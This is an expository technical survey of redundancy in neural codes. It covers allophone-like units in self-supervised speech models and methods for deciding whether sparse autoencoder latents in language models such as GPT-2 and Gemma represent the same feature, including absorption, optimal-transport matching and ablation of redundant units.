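Phonemes often sound different in different contexts. In American English, the "t" in "tap" has a puff of air that the "t" in "stop" lacks, and the "t" in "butter" is a quick tap of the tongue. Linguists call these variants allophones. If two units both represent "t" but occur next to different sounds, they may correspond to different allophones.

*Leveraging Allophony in Self-Supervised Speech Models for Atypical Pronunciation Assessment* (Choi, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly the vectors for each phoneme depend on the surrounding sounds. The study used recordings of healthy speakers from TORGO, a corpus of English speech, and divided each phoneme's vectors into 32 clusters. The score was the mutual information between the cluster and the types of sound before and after the phoneme, divided by the entropy of those surroundings. Clusters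 from two speech models, WavLM and XLS-R, scored higher than clusters from standard summaries of the audio spectrum. Many combinations of surrounding sounds are rare, which tends to inflate mutual information, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the individual scores.

Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, offer a possible mechanism. They calculated the average difference between vectors for voiced and unvoiced sounds, and then the same difference for frames whose *previous* sound was voiced or unvoiced. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, and other features behaved similarly. As an approximation, we can write a frame's vector as

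$$r \approx v_{-1}(\text{previous sound}) + v_0(\text{current sound}) + v_{+1}(\text{next sound}).$$

Because the parts are nearly perpendicular, the squared distance between two frames is roughly the sum of the squared distances for each part. Two frames of the same phoneme therefore lie further apart when their neighbours differ. Since k-means groups vectors by squared distance, and the neighbours' parts are shorter than the current sound's, we expect it to separate the phonemes first and then, with more clusters, split each phoneme by its neighbours. This is an inference, because the 2026 study examined the vectors and not clusters of them.

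Nearby sounds may not be the only relevant context. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) reports that removing phoneme information from HuBERT's vectors made word discovery more accurate. This suggests that the model learned more than local context, although its training, which masks at least 200 milliseconds (about three phonemes) at a time, could have taught it only that. So two units with the same neighbouring phonemes could still occur in different words.

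A difference in context also doesn't prove a difference in sound. Since the vectors encode neighbouring sounds, k-means could give different units to two frames that sound the same. *emg2speech* (2025) found several HuBERT units with the same most probable phoneme and attributed them to context, but also noted that these phonemes are common in conversation. As with common words in a GAN, they could have more units just because they are common.

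### Units as parts of a phoneme

Wells, Tang and Richmond (2022), in *Phonetic Analysis of Self-supervised Representations of English Speech*, interpret HuBERT's units as events smaller than a phoneme. To say "t", a speaker first blocks the air and then releases it, and the two stages tend to get different units. Because a single "t" needs both units, they aren't variants of each other, even though they share a phoneme.

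Abdullah, Shaik and colleagues (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Self-supervised Discrete Representations of Speech*, compare this interpretation with the one based on context. They treat each phoneme as a probability distribution over the 640 units of wav2vec 2.0 or XLSR, two other speech models. The average entropy was 3.97 bits for wav2vec 2.0 and 3.52 bits for XLSR, or about 16 and 11 equally likely units. Every phoneme was spread over more than one unit. Vowels were spread over more units than consonants, and "v" over more than "f".

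Abdullah and colleagues conclude that the units correspond to events smaller than a phoneme, as Wells and colleagues found. The entropies can't establish this, because they ignore the order of the units. Suppose one vowel always begins with unit 5 and switches to unit 9 halfway through, while another consists entirely of unit 5 in half its occurrences and entirely of unit 9 in the rest. Both vowels have an entropy of 1 bit, but the units are successive parts of the first vowel and alternative codes for the second.

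The absence of zero entropies is also weaker evidence of alternative codes than it seems. Both models choose one unit from each of two codebooks for every frame. If both choices count towards the distribution, a phoneme's entropy is at least 1 bit, even when the phoneme always gets the same pair. The units in that pair aren't alternatives, because they are active together.

Both interpretations can be true of the same model. To separate them, we could measure how much $H(C|Y)$, the uncertainty about the unit given the phoneme, falls when we also know the position within the phoneme, and then when we add the neighbouring sounds and the speaker. Units whose choice is still unpredictable would be the best candidates for interchangeable codes. Abdullah and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for these sources of variation.

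Labrak, Dufour and Rouvier (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training*, plotted how often each WavLM unit coincided with each phoneme, with 125 units and with 250. With 250, each phoneme still had its own set of units, and the additional units weren't scattered across unrelated phonemes. The plots show that the units fit the phonemes well, but not whether the units for one phoneme are interchangeable.

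Labrak and colleagues also trained language models to predict the next unit, and their results provide some indirect evidence about whether units are interchangeable. If we replaced each of 125 units with four exact duplicates and chose among them at random each time, the average loss would rise by at least $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, because no language model could predict the choice. In the smallest language model, going from 125 to 500 units instead lowered the loss from 2.149 to 2.048 with WavLM units and raised it only from 2.240 to 2.348 with HuBERT units. The additional distinctions must therefore be largely predictable from earlier units, unlike a random choice between duplicates.

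This comparison is approximate because the 500 units aren't subdivisions of the 125 and the same unit often repeats over several frames. Predictability also doesn't prove that the units sound different, since context could determine which of two identical-sounding units appears.

The loss rose much more at 2,500 units, to 4.010, but a larger language model with the same units reached 2.674. Much of the rise therefore came from the difficulty of learning so many units in a short training run rather than from exact duplicates.

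### Synthesising speech and encoding it again

Sicherman and Adi's circular resynthesis looks for interchangeable units without any phoneme labels. It has four steps.

1. Encode real recordings as sequences of units.
2. Synthesise speech from these sequences with a vocoder.
3. Encode the synthetic speech as units again.
4. Compare the two sequences for each recording and count how often each unit has changed into each other unit.

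If unit 12 often comes back as unit 31, and 31 as 12, the synthetic sounds may be so similar that the encoder can't reliably separate them. Sicherman and Adi use these swaps to adjust the distance between two clusters:

$$D(i,j) = \lVert m_i - m_j \rVert \left[1 - \frac{CR(i,j)+CR(j,i)}{2}\right].$$

Here $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the cluster centres, and $CR(i,j)$ is the rate at which $i$ changes into $j$. Suppose 20% of the occurrences of unit 12 change into 31, and 10% of the occurrences of 31 change into 12. The average is 15%, so a distance of 10 shrinks to 8.5, which makes the clusters more likely to merge.

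The method can count synthesis errors as redundancy. If the vocoder synthesises a rare phoneme badly, the encoder may assign the audio to a different phoneme's unit. Frames near the border between two clusters may also swap easily, even when most frames in those clusters are distinct. The method can also miss redundancy, because a vocoder could preserve a difference that the encoder detects but a listener wouldn't notice. We should therefore listen to speech synthesised from both units before treating frequent swaps as proof that the units are interchangeable.

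### Merging the codes

Treating two codes as one loses no information about the output if they are exact duplicates, but if they are variants, it loses information about the property that distinguishes them. In Beguš's five-word network, merging the two codes that mostly produce "water" would reduce the mutual information between code and word by only 0.02 bits out of 1.55, although the codes clearly differ. Merging them would also remove the best way of choosing "oily". A merging test can miss differences in any property we don't measure, such as the speaker when we measure only words.

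Speech researchers often use the ABX test to check which distinctions a representation preserves. *A* and *X* are different recordings of the same short sound sequence, such as "bag", and *B* is a recording of a similar one, such as "beg". An error occurs when the representation of *X* is closer to that of *B* than to that of *A*. Random guessing gives a 50% error rate. All three recordings come from one speaker in the within-speaker test, while *X* comes from a different speaker in the across-speaker test.

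*DiscoPhon* (Poli, Khentout and colleagues, 2026) explains that the test is stricter for discrete units because two recordings of the same sound sequence must get the same sequence of units. Using two units for the same vowel can therefore cause errors, and merging the units can remove these errors.

Sicherman and Adi started with 2,000 clusters and merged them down to 50, 100 or 200. They did this by applying k-means again to the cluster centres, by repeatedly joining nearby clusters (hierarchical merging), or by hierarchical merging with the distance adjusted for swaps. They compared each result with ordinary k-means using the same final number of units. The table gives the across-speaker error rates.

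| Model and units | Ordinary k-means | Second k-means | Hierarchical | Hierarchical, with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPC, 50 | 7.83 | 6.77 | 11.46 | 10.56 |
| CPC, 100 | 7.07 | 7.13 | 8.26 | 7.49 |
| CPC, 200 | 7.35 | 7.10 | 7.28 | 7.13 |
| HuBERT, 50 | 8.93 | 6.83 | 7.43 | 7.67 |
| HuBERT, 100 | 7.47 | 6.50 | 6.54 | 6.32 |
| HuBERT, 200 | 7.49 | 6.42 | 6.46 | 6.07 |

For HuBERT, every method reduced errors both across and within speakers. For CPC, another speech model, only six of the 18 results improved. At 100 units, all three methods were worse than ordinary k-means, though the second k-means only slightly. At 50 units, both hierarchical methods made many more errors, probably because they merged units for different phonemes.

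Adjusting for swaps improved hierarchical merging in nine of 12 comparisons and gave the lowest across-speaker error overall, 6.07%. This is some evidence that swaps help identify units worth merging. But the second k-means, which doesn't use swaps, did better in four of the six rows, so much of the improvement came from clustering in two stages.

Merging also removed much more speaker information from CPC units than from HuBERT units. With 200 CPC units, a classifier identified the speaker 63.70% of the time after ordinary k-means but only 22.59% of the time after hierarchical merging with swaps. The corresponding figures for HuBERT were 65.19% and 62.96%. Many of the merged CPC units had probably distinguished speakers, so they were redundant only if we ignore the speaker.

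We can't tell from these results how much the merging itself worsened the ABX score, because Sicherman and Adi give no score for the original 2,000 units. To test whether particular units are interchangeable, we would compare scores before and after merging them. As a control, we could merge randomly chosen pairs of units that are as common and as far apart as the ones being tested.

Choi and colleagues (2025) give a reason not to merge all the clusters for a phoneme. They used the 32 clusters to judge how far disordered or non-native speech departed from typical pronunciation. On four of five data sets, their method matched human ratings better than the methods they tested with one cluster per phoneme, although the gain was tiny on two of those four. Their method also calculated the scores differently, so keeping the clusters separate may not explain all of the improvement.

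Poli and colleagues tested both many-to-one and one-to-one mappings on speech in 12 languages. They describe their 256 units as "essentially allophonic variants", but their best model's units explained only about 65% of the phoneme entropy in the test languages. Many units were therefore variants that also represented more than one phoneme.

One of Poli and colleagues' models had a phoneme error rate of 61.67% in the test languages with 256 units, and 136.62% with one unit per phoneme and one for silence. The rate can exceed 100% because inserted phonemes also count as errors. They attribute the higher rate to the strict one-to-one assignment rather than the smaller number of units. But both changed at once, along with the method of producing the units, so the comparison can't separate their effects. They suggest grouping a larger set of units in stages, much as Sicherman and Adi did.

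## Deciding whether two sparse autoencoder latents are the same feature

The codes of a speech GAN are inputs, so we know in advance what they are and can set each one. A language model has no such inputs, so researchers trying to interpret it have to look for codes in its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate program that learns a large dictionary of components, called latents, and describes each list with a few of them. If two latents seem to mean the same thing, the redundancy may be in the SAE's description and not in the language model.

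### A learned description of the activations

For each token (a word or part of a word), the language model produces an activation vector $a$. The SAE's encoder turns $a$ into values $h_1,\dots,h_m$, which are never negative and are mostly zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as

$$\hat a = b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j d_j.$$

Latent $j$ consists of the value $h_j$, which changes with the text, and the direction $d_j$, which is fixed after training. A latent for punctuation would have a positive value at commas and full stops and add a multiple of the same direction each time.

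Training minimises the squared error $\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the sum of the values. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest values for each token. Neither objective includes a term for meaning or for how the language model's later layers use the vector.

An SAE can learn several latents for something that has no parts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an example by Makelov and colleagues, who used artificial data scattered around two centres in a 100-dimensional space. Two latents would match how the data was generated. But a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined error and penalty than the best dictionary of two for every penalty weight up to about 7.

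A clear description of a latent doesn't prove that it captures a property of the language model either. Korznikov and colleagues, also cited in the survey, froze some of the SAE's weights at or near their random starting values and trained the rest. They tested how well a written description of each latent predicted when it would be active. These SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses "latent" for the learned component and "feature" for a property of the language model that the latent may capture.

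### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, several latents divide the inputs that a single latent could have covered. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks. Since only one of these is active at a given token, they are alternative codes for punctuation.

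Whether two latents count as redundant depends on the labels, as it does with words and pronunciations. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a human concept as a set of inputs and a latent as the set of inputs that activate it. One concept can then overlap with several latents, and vice versa.

Zhang and colleagues also show that a concept can need several latents at once. With the simplest encoder, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so a single latent can't pick out a concept whose examples are surrounded by other data. Several latents can do so if all of them must be active, and in that case none of them is redundant.

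Sometimes a feature splits into latents with no obvious labels. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found a binary property, concerning the order of names in a sentence, spread over at least ten latents. Each latent was active on a small set of prompts with no clear theme, and the sets hardly overlapped. Shi and colleagues found no study that tested whether such latents have different roles in the model.

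In feature absorption, a general latent is inactive on some inputs that have its feature because a more specific latent represents the feature there instead. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in an SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B that was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. When they removed the "short" latent's contribution, the model's score for the correct first letter fell by more than 6 relative to the average score for the wrong letters. Removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when they first removed the part of the "short" latent's direction that indicated the letter S. This is good evidence that the latent had absorbed the spelling information, though it covers only one latent in one SAE.

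Absorption happens because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose a general feature with direction $w_1$ is present alone on 20% of tokens, and together with a specific feature with direction $w_2$ on another 5%. The directions are perpendicular, and each feature has the value 1 when present. An SAE with one latent per feature has an average penalty of $0.2 + 2\times0.05 = 0.30$. Another SAE could use the single direction $w_1+w_2$ when both features are present and switch the general latent off. It reconstructs every vector just as well, but its penalty is $0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25$. Part of this reduction comes from using a longer direction, but the penalty is still lower, at about 0.27, if every direction must have length 1.

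Narrow dictionaries have the opposite problem. With fewer latents than features, an SAE can lower its error by merging features that tend to occur together, which produces the equivalent of a mixed code. Shi and colleagues point out that this may not be a mistake, because the language model may merge the features too. We can't tell from the SAE's reconstruction error whether the language model does so.

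### Three measures of similarity

Suvorikova and colleagues compare latents from two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model. They define three similarity measures, each with a maximum of 1.

Decoder similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If both have length 1, this is $d_j\cdot d_k$. Activation similarity compares the values across inputs:

$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_jh_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[h_k^2]}}.$$

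The cosine similarity between two latents' activations is 0 if the latents are never active together and 1 if their values are always proportional. It differs from correlation: two independent latents that are each active on half of all tokens, always with the same value, have a cosine similarity of 0.5 but a correlation of 0.

Effect similarity compares what happens to the model's output when we remove each latent's contribution. If $F$ is the function from the activation vector to the output, such as the scores for possible next tokens, removing latent $j$ changes the output by

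$$e_j = F(a-h_jd_j)-F(a).$$

The similarity is the average of $e_j\cdot e_k$ over inputs, rescaled in the same way as activation similarity.

The first two measures can give completely different results, even when both latents belong to an SAE that reconstructs every vector perfectly. To prove this, Suvorikova and colleagues first consider vectors that all point in one direction $g$, so that $a = zg$ with $z\ge0$. One latent has the value $z$ when $z$ is at most 2, the other has the value $z$ when $z$ is above 2, and each is 0 otherwise. Both use the direction $g$, so their decoder similarity is 1, but they are never active together, so their activation similarity is 0.

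For the reverse case, let $a = z(g_1+g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are perpendicular. One latent has direction $g_1$ and the other $g_2$, and both always have the value $z$, so their decoder similarity is 0 and their activation similarity is 1.

The first pair are alternative codes, and the second pair are parallel carriers, since we can infer $z$ from either value. Searching only by decoder direction would miss the parallel carriers, and searching only by activation would miss the alternative codes.

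Effect similarity doesn't solve the problem. If removing a latent makes only a small change, we can approximate the effect as $-h_jJd_j$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to small changes in $a$. When $J$ is the same for every input, the linearised effect similarity is

$$s(j,k) = \rho(j,k)\,\cos(Jd_j,Jd_k).$$

A cosine can't exceed 1 in absolute value, so $|s(j,k)|\le\rho(j,k)$. If two latents have an activation similarity of 0.2, their linearised effect similarity can't be above 0.2, however similar their effects are when they are active. When $J$ varies with the input, a similar bound holds, but it gives more weight to inputs where the output responds strongly.

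This is a serious limitation when looking for alternative codes. The two latents that share the direction $g$ change the output in exactly the same way, but their linearised effect similarity is zero because they are never active together. A low score therefore doesn't show that two latents affect the output differently. The second factor, $\cos(Jd_j,Jd_k)$, is more useful on its own for finding alternative codes.

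That factor can also differ greatly from decoder similarity. If the output does not depend on the part that two directions share, only their differences affect it. Suvorikova and colleagues construct two almost parallel directions with opposite effects. In one version, the decoder similarity is 0.98 and the cosine between the effects is −1. Perpendicular directions can also have identical effects.

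The bound applies to small changes, and removing a latent completely may not be a small change. For example, if $F(z)=z+Kz^3$, the linear approximation at $z=0$ predicts that subtracting 1 from $z$ will change the output by −1. The actual change is $-1-K$, which is far from −1 if $K$ is large. Suvorikova and colleagues give a second bound with correction terms for this error, but it requires a limit on how sharply $F$ curves.

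### Matching one latent with several

Similarities between pairs of latents don't determine how to match whole dictionaries. For this, Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport, a method for moving a quantity from one set of places to another with the least total effort.

Each latent's weight is its share of its dictionary's total energy, where the energy of latent $j$ is the average of $h_j^2$. A transport plan is a table of the amounts of weight $P_{jk}$ to move from latent $j$ in the first dictionary to latent $k$ in the second. Each row must add up to the weight of $j$, and each column to the weight of $k$. The best plan minimizes the sum of $2(1-\rho(j,k))P_{jk}$ over all pairs, so it mostly matches latents that are active together. The method also adds a term to this sum, with strength $\varepsilon$, that spreads the matches out and makes the best plan unique.

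Suppose the first dictionary has a latent with value $z$, and the second splits it in two. Both new latents keep the original direction. One takes the value $z$ on inputs with 70% of the original energy, and the other does so on the inputs with the remaining 30%. For the first, the activation similarity to the original is

$$\frac{0.7\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z^2]\times0.7\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]}} = \sqrt{0.7}\approx0.837,$$

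and for the second it is $\sqrt{0.3}\approx0.548$. These numbers add up to more than 1, so we can't read them as shares. The transport plan assigns fractions of 0.7 and 0.3 to the two latents.

If we match the original latent only with its nearest neighbour, we find the latent with similarity 0.837 and miss the one that covers the other 30%. Starting from the smaller latent may not help. Its nearest neighbour is the original, but their similarity of 0.548 is below a threshold of 0.7, so we would probably call it a new feature. In an equal ten-way split, every similarity would be about 0.32, so nothing would match at that threshold. Decoder similarity is 1 for both parts of the 70/30 split, so it would show that they are related but not how they divide the inputs.

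When we compare only these three latents, all of the original's energy must go to the other two, so the weights alone determine the transport fractions. We would get 0.7 and 0.3 even if the two latents were unrelated to the original. In a full dictionary, the similarities also affect the fractions, but because energy can go to any of the other latents, the fractions may no longer match the split.

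A low total cost can't be used to test for a split either. In this example, the two dictionaries reconstruct every vector identically, but the cost is $0.7\times0.327+0.3\times0.905\approx0.50$ out of a possible 2.

Absorption can produce exactly the same fractions as splitting. If a specific latent absorbs 30% of a general latent's energy, the general latent's similarities are again 0.837 and 0.548, and in the simplest model its energy divides 0.7 to 0.3. We can distinguish the two cases by checking what else the latents match, because the absorbing latent also receives all the energy of the specific latent from the first dictionary, whereas each part of a split has only one source.

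### Comparisons on four language models

Suvorikova and colleagues applied the method to SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. The smallest model they used was TinyStories-1M, which writes simple children's stories. They trained five SAEs on it, each with 64 latents, and compared them on 768 passages about animals and 768 about family. The table gives averages over the ten pairs of SAEs. A latent's nearest latent is the most similar one in the other SAE.

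| Agreement between SAEs | Animals | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder similarity to the nearest latent | 0.435 | 0.435 |
| Latents with a decoder match of at least 0.7 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Activation similarity to the nearest latent | 0.626 | 0.625 |
| Latents with an activation match of at least 0.7 | 30.9% | 28.7% |

The estimated fraction of latents that two runs share therefore ranges from about 1% to 31%, depending on the measure. Some of that gap may come from latents that activate often enough to overlap by chance. With one-to-one matching, the average activation similarity was 0.57, but the average correlation, which corrects for chance overlap, was 0.48.

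In one case, latents from two SAEs both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On the family passages, 98.75% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight. The second latent was probably broader. However, the fractions don't prove that the two have the same meaning or effect on the output.

With $\varepsilon = 0.30$, the average transport cost was 1.028 for animals and 1.054 for family. The difference is only 2.6%, but it held for all 190 pairs when Suvorikova and colleagues increased the number of SAEs to 20. About 64% of the difference came from changes in the latents' weights between topics and 36% from changes in their similarities. So even for fixed SAEs, the measured agreement depends on the text we use.

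They then trained five SAEs with 3,072 latents and five with 6,144 on each of three larger models. The results below use $\varepsilon=0.10$. The last column shows how much of a dictionary's weight stayed on the same latent when they compared the dictionary with itself.

| Model | Latents | Family cost minus animal cost | Pairs with higher family cost | Weight kept in self-comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
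| TinyStories-1M | 64 | 0.0220 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| TinyStories-33M | 3,072 | −0.0007 | 4 of 10 | 76% |
| TinyStories-33M | 6,144 | 0.0021 | 8 of 10 | 73% |
| GPT-2 small | 3,072 | −0.0003 | 5 of 10 | 81% |
| GPT-2 small | 6,144 | 0.0050 | 10 of 10 | 77% |
| Pythia-160M | 3,072 | −0.0026 | 3 of 10 | 29% |
| Pythia-160M | 6,144 | −0.0011 | 5 of 10 | 28% |

The difference between topics mostly disappeared. With ten SAEs of 3,072 latents, the confidence intervals included zero for all three larger models.

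A more consistent finding is that, in the three larger models, the disagreement between runs was concentrated in weak latents, which contribute little to the reconstruction. The weakest latents had about 10% of the energy but accounted for 28–40% of the transport cost, while a few strong latents had about half of the energy and accounted for only 16–29%. Many of the strongest latents responded to punctuation and common function words.

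When the Pythia dictionary was compared with itself, the plan still moved over 70% of the weight to other latents, so the fractions for individual Pythia latents are weak evidence about splitting. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would blur the matches less but make the plan more sensitive to errors in the similarities.

### Different widths and different seeds

If SAEs recovered the language model's own features, a wider dictionary would add missing features and leave the rest unchanged. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They use "canonical units" to mean a unique and complete list of features that we can't break down further.

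Shi and colleagues tested whether a smaller SAE was complete by adding latents from a larger one. Latents whose directions were unlike any in the smaller SAE improved its reconstruction. Adding all of them reduced the squared error by about 10%, so the smaller SAE was incomplete.

To test whether latents break down further, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first. A latent for "red triangle", for example, might be a combination of "red" and "triangle". Their meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and explained 55% of the variance in the 49,152 directions of an SAE for GPT-2, using about four latents per direction. They also found that latents in larger SAEs often decompose into combinations of latents from a smaller one.

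This is good evidence that a latent's identity depends on the size of the dictionary, but weaker evidence that latents are made of the parts the meta-SAE found. The meta-SAE left 45% of the variance unexplained and, as a sparse autoencoder, may introduce splits and merges of its own. It also used only the latents' directions, so we don't know whether a latent and its supposed parts are active on the same text. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the size of the SAE to suit the task, so a count of latents per feature means little without that size.

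In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs of the same size that differed only in their random seed. In SAEs with about 131,000 latents for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents appeared in both runs. Latents also differed between seeds in several layers of three language models. TopK SAEs varied more across seeds than SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty, even at the same level of sparsity.

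Although only 30% of the latents match, the other 70% aren't necessarily false or redundant. Two runs could divide the same feature at different points, so that none of the parts match well. But if a feature has two latents in one run and one in the next, we can't attribute the extra latent to the language model, because the model is the same in both runs.

Martin-Linares and Ling tried to isolate latents that survive retraining. They trained an SAE with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, kept the latents that mattered most for predicting the next token, and repeated this for seven cycles. They selected 197 latents in both of the last two cycles. At the start of each cycle, they copied over the selected latents' encoder weights and froze them, so the later runs didn't have to find those latents again. The 197 latents therefore remained useful when everything around them changed, but they aren't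 a count of the features that independent runs agree on.

### Penalising redundant latents

Another approach is to discourage redundancy during training. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, add a penalty that looks at a whole batch of inputs at once. For each latent $i$, it finds the latent $j$ with the most similar direction and adds

$$(\hat d_i\cdot\hat d_j)^2\left(\lVert Z_i\rVert_2+\lVert Z_j\rVert_2\right),$$

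where $\hat d$ is a direction rescaled to length 1 and $Z_i$ lists latent $i$'s values across the batch. If the cosine is negative, the penalty is zero.

If the original latent's list of values has a Euclidean length of 1, a 70/30 split produces two lists with lengths of 0.837 and 0.548. These add up to 1.38, so a penalty on the total length is 38% higher for the split than for the single latent. The ordinary sparsity penalty is the same either way, because only one of the two parts is active at a time.

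Jin and colleagues describe C2R as penalising similar latents that are active together, but its formula depends on the cosine between the latents' directions and the size of their values, not on whether they are active together. C2R can therefore act on alternative codes, but it can't detect parallel carriers with perpendicular directions. It may also push apart or merge latents that have similar directions but different effects. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately aligned.

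They tested it on Gemma-2-2B, training five SAEs with 65,536 latents each for every method. They added the penalty to Batch TopK, the standard method. Matryoshka SAEs train small sets of latents to reconstruct the activations on their own, which favours general features, and OrtSAE penalises similar directions.

| Method | Output preserved | Similarity of directions | Absorption | Latents per letter |
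|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.962 | 0.333 | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 ± 0.07 |
| Matryoshka | 0.960 | 0.187 | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 ± 0.04 |
| OrtSAE | 0.962 | 0.104 | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 ± 0.02 |
| C2R | 0.963 | 0.099 | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 ± 0.02 |

C2R improved on Batch TopK, cutting absorption by about two thirds without making reconstruction worse. Its advantage over OrtSAE is small compared with the variation between runs. Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption. Jin and colleagues object that Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations less well, but in this test these SAEs scored only 0.003 lower than C2R on preserving the model's output.

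The lower similarity of directions isn't independent evidence, because the penalty directly rewards it. The evidence on splitting is also weak. The last column measures how many latents it takes to detect a word's first letter. If it averages over all 26 letters, Batch TopK used about 2.5 extra latents for the whole alphabet and C2R used one, so there was little splitting of this kind to remove.

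The paper's theoretical guarantee is limited as well. Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of the general latent's value that the specific latent takes over. The sum of the two lengths rises with $\alpha$, and so discourages absorption, only when

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{A/B}}.$$

Here $A$ is the general feature's total energy where the specific one is absent, and $B$ is the energy of what the specific latent adds. Jin and colleagues report that the condition held for 88.1% of 4,555 pairs with absorption. The median of $A/B$ was about 82, which gives a threshold of 0.10. Below that threshold, the sum of lengths falls as absorption increases, so minimising it alone would lead to a small amount of absorption. Only the cosine factor, which is zero for perpendicular directions, brings $\alpha$ the rest of the way to zero.

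How much these results mean also depends on how reliable the absorption score is. Chanin and colleagues, who introduced it, reported average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in wider and sparser SAEs. But Shi and colleagues note that the rates depend on three hand-set thresholds, and that the test counts a case only if a single latent does most of the absorbing. It would miss cases where several latents together absorb a general one. Nobody has estimated how often the test gives false positives.

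The original test also covers only first-letter spelling, and it stops working from layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B onwards, because the model has by then moved the letter information to another token. Spelling is convenient to test because we know the first letter of every word. The rates may be different for a feature such as "punctuation" or "mathematics", where researchers would first have to decide which inputs count.

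## Intervening when several codes or units can do the same job

Similarity scores can suggest that two codes or latents do the same job, but to find out whether they do, we have to change the model and see what happens to its output. The usual change is ablation, which replaces a unit's value with zero, its average, or its value on an unrelated input. When something else can do the same job, a unit can matter even if ablating it leaves the output unchanged. The reason differs between alternative codes and parallel carriers.

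### Blocking alternative codes

In the earlier example, two of the four equally likely codes produce "water". If we stop sampling $c_1$ and keep the other three equally likely, the model still produces "water" through $c_2$, but its share of the outputs falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Blocking $c_1$ therefore has an effect if we measure how often the word appears, but not if we only check whether it can appear. To remove "water" entirely, we have to block both codes.

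In Beguš's five-word network, $c_3$ and $c_4$ produced all 145 recordings of "water". Without $c_3$, 61 of the remaining 400 recordings would be "water". Without either code, none of the remaining 300 would be, which puts the true rate of "water" below about 1% with 95% confidence. But the two codes also produced all 36 recordings of "oily", so blocking both would remove that word too. When we remove a group of codes, we should therefore report everything that disappears.

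We have to block a code by not sampling it. If we instead set its variable to 0 in a one-hot network, the input becomes all zeros. The network never received that input in training, so the output could change just because the input is unfamiliar.

Inside a language model, we can't choose an alternative latent for the same input. Suppose commas and full stops have separate latents. If we remove the comma latent's contribution at a comma, the full-stop latent stays at zero and nothing replaces what we removed. The effect should be visible at commas and absent at full stops. It could look negligible when averaged over a large body of text because most tokens aren't commas, so we should measure it where the latent is active.

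### Removing parallel carriers

Let $Y = 1$ if unit $A$ or unit $B$ is active, and suppose that both are active on the input we are studying.

| Intervention | $A$ | $B$ | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove $A$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove $B$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either $A$ or $B$ alone doesn't change $Y$, but removing both does. Each single removal also tests what the remaining unit does alone, so the two single removals show that neither unit is necessary and that each is sufficient.

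Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, discusses this problem, which philosophers call overdetermination. In the standard example, two people throw rocks at a bottle at once. Either rock alone would have broken it, so if we remove one rock at a time, the bottle still breaks and we conclude that neither rock was a cause. Mueller argues that studies that ablate one component at a time will systematically miss such causes. These studies may also give a biased picture of the network, because some kinds of information may be stored redundantly more often than others.

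In a real network, removing one of two redundant units is more likely to have a small effect than exactly none. Suppose $Y$ is a logistic function of the total input, which is −2 with both units removed and rises by 4 for each active unit. $Y$ is then 0.12 with neither unit, 0.88 with one and nearly 1 with both. Removing one unit lowers $Y$ by 0.12, and removing both lowers it by 0.88. A researcher who tested units one at a time and kept only those with an effect above 0.2 would discard both. We can recognise the redundancy because the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects.

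Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When components have the same effect, their contributions often add up, so ablating any one of them produces a measurable change. The argument shows that single ablations can miss causes, but not how often they do.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide an effect among several units. We start with every unit removed, restore them one at a time, and credit each with the resulting change in $Y$. A unit's share is its average credit over all possible orders. Whichever of $A$ and $B$ we restore first gets a credit of 1 and the other gets 0, so each unit's share is one half. With ten parallel carriers, each would get 0.1, even though any of them could produce the whole effect alone.

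The shares don't reveal whether units are redundant. If $Y$ required both $A$ and $B$, whichever unit we restored second would get all the credit, and the shares would again be one half. We can separate the cases with the interaction

$$v(A,B) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing),$$

where $v$ is the value of $Y$ when only the listed units are active. The interaction is −1 if either unit is enough, +1 if both are necessary, and 0 if each adds half of the effect.

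### Backup units

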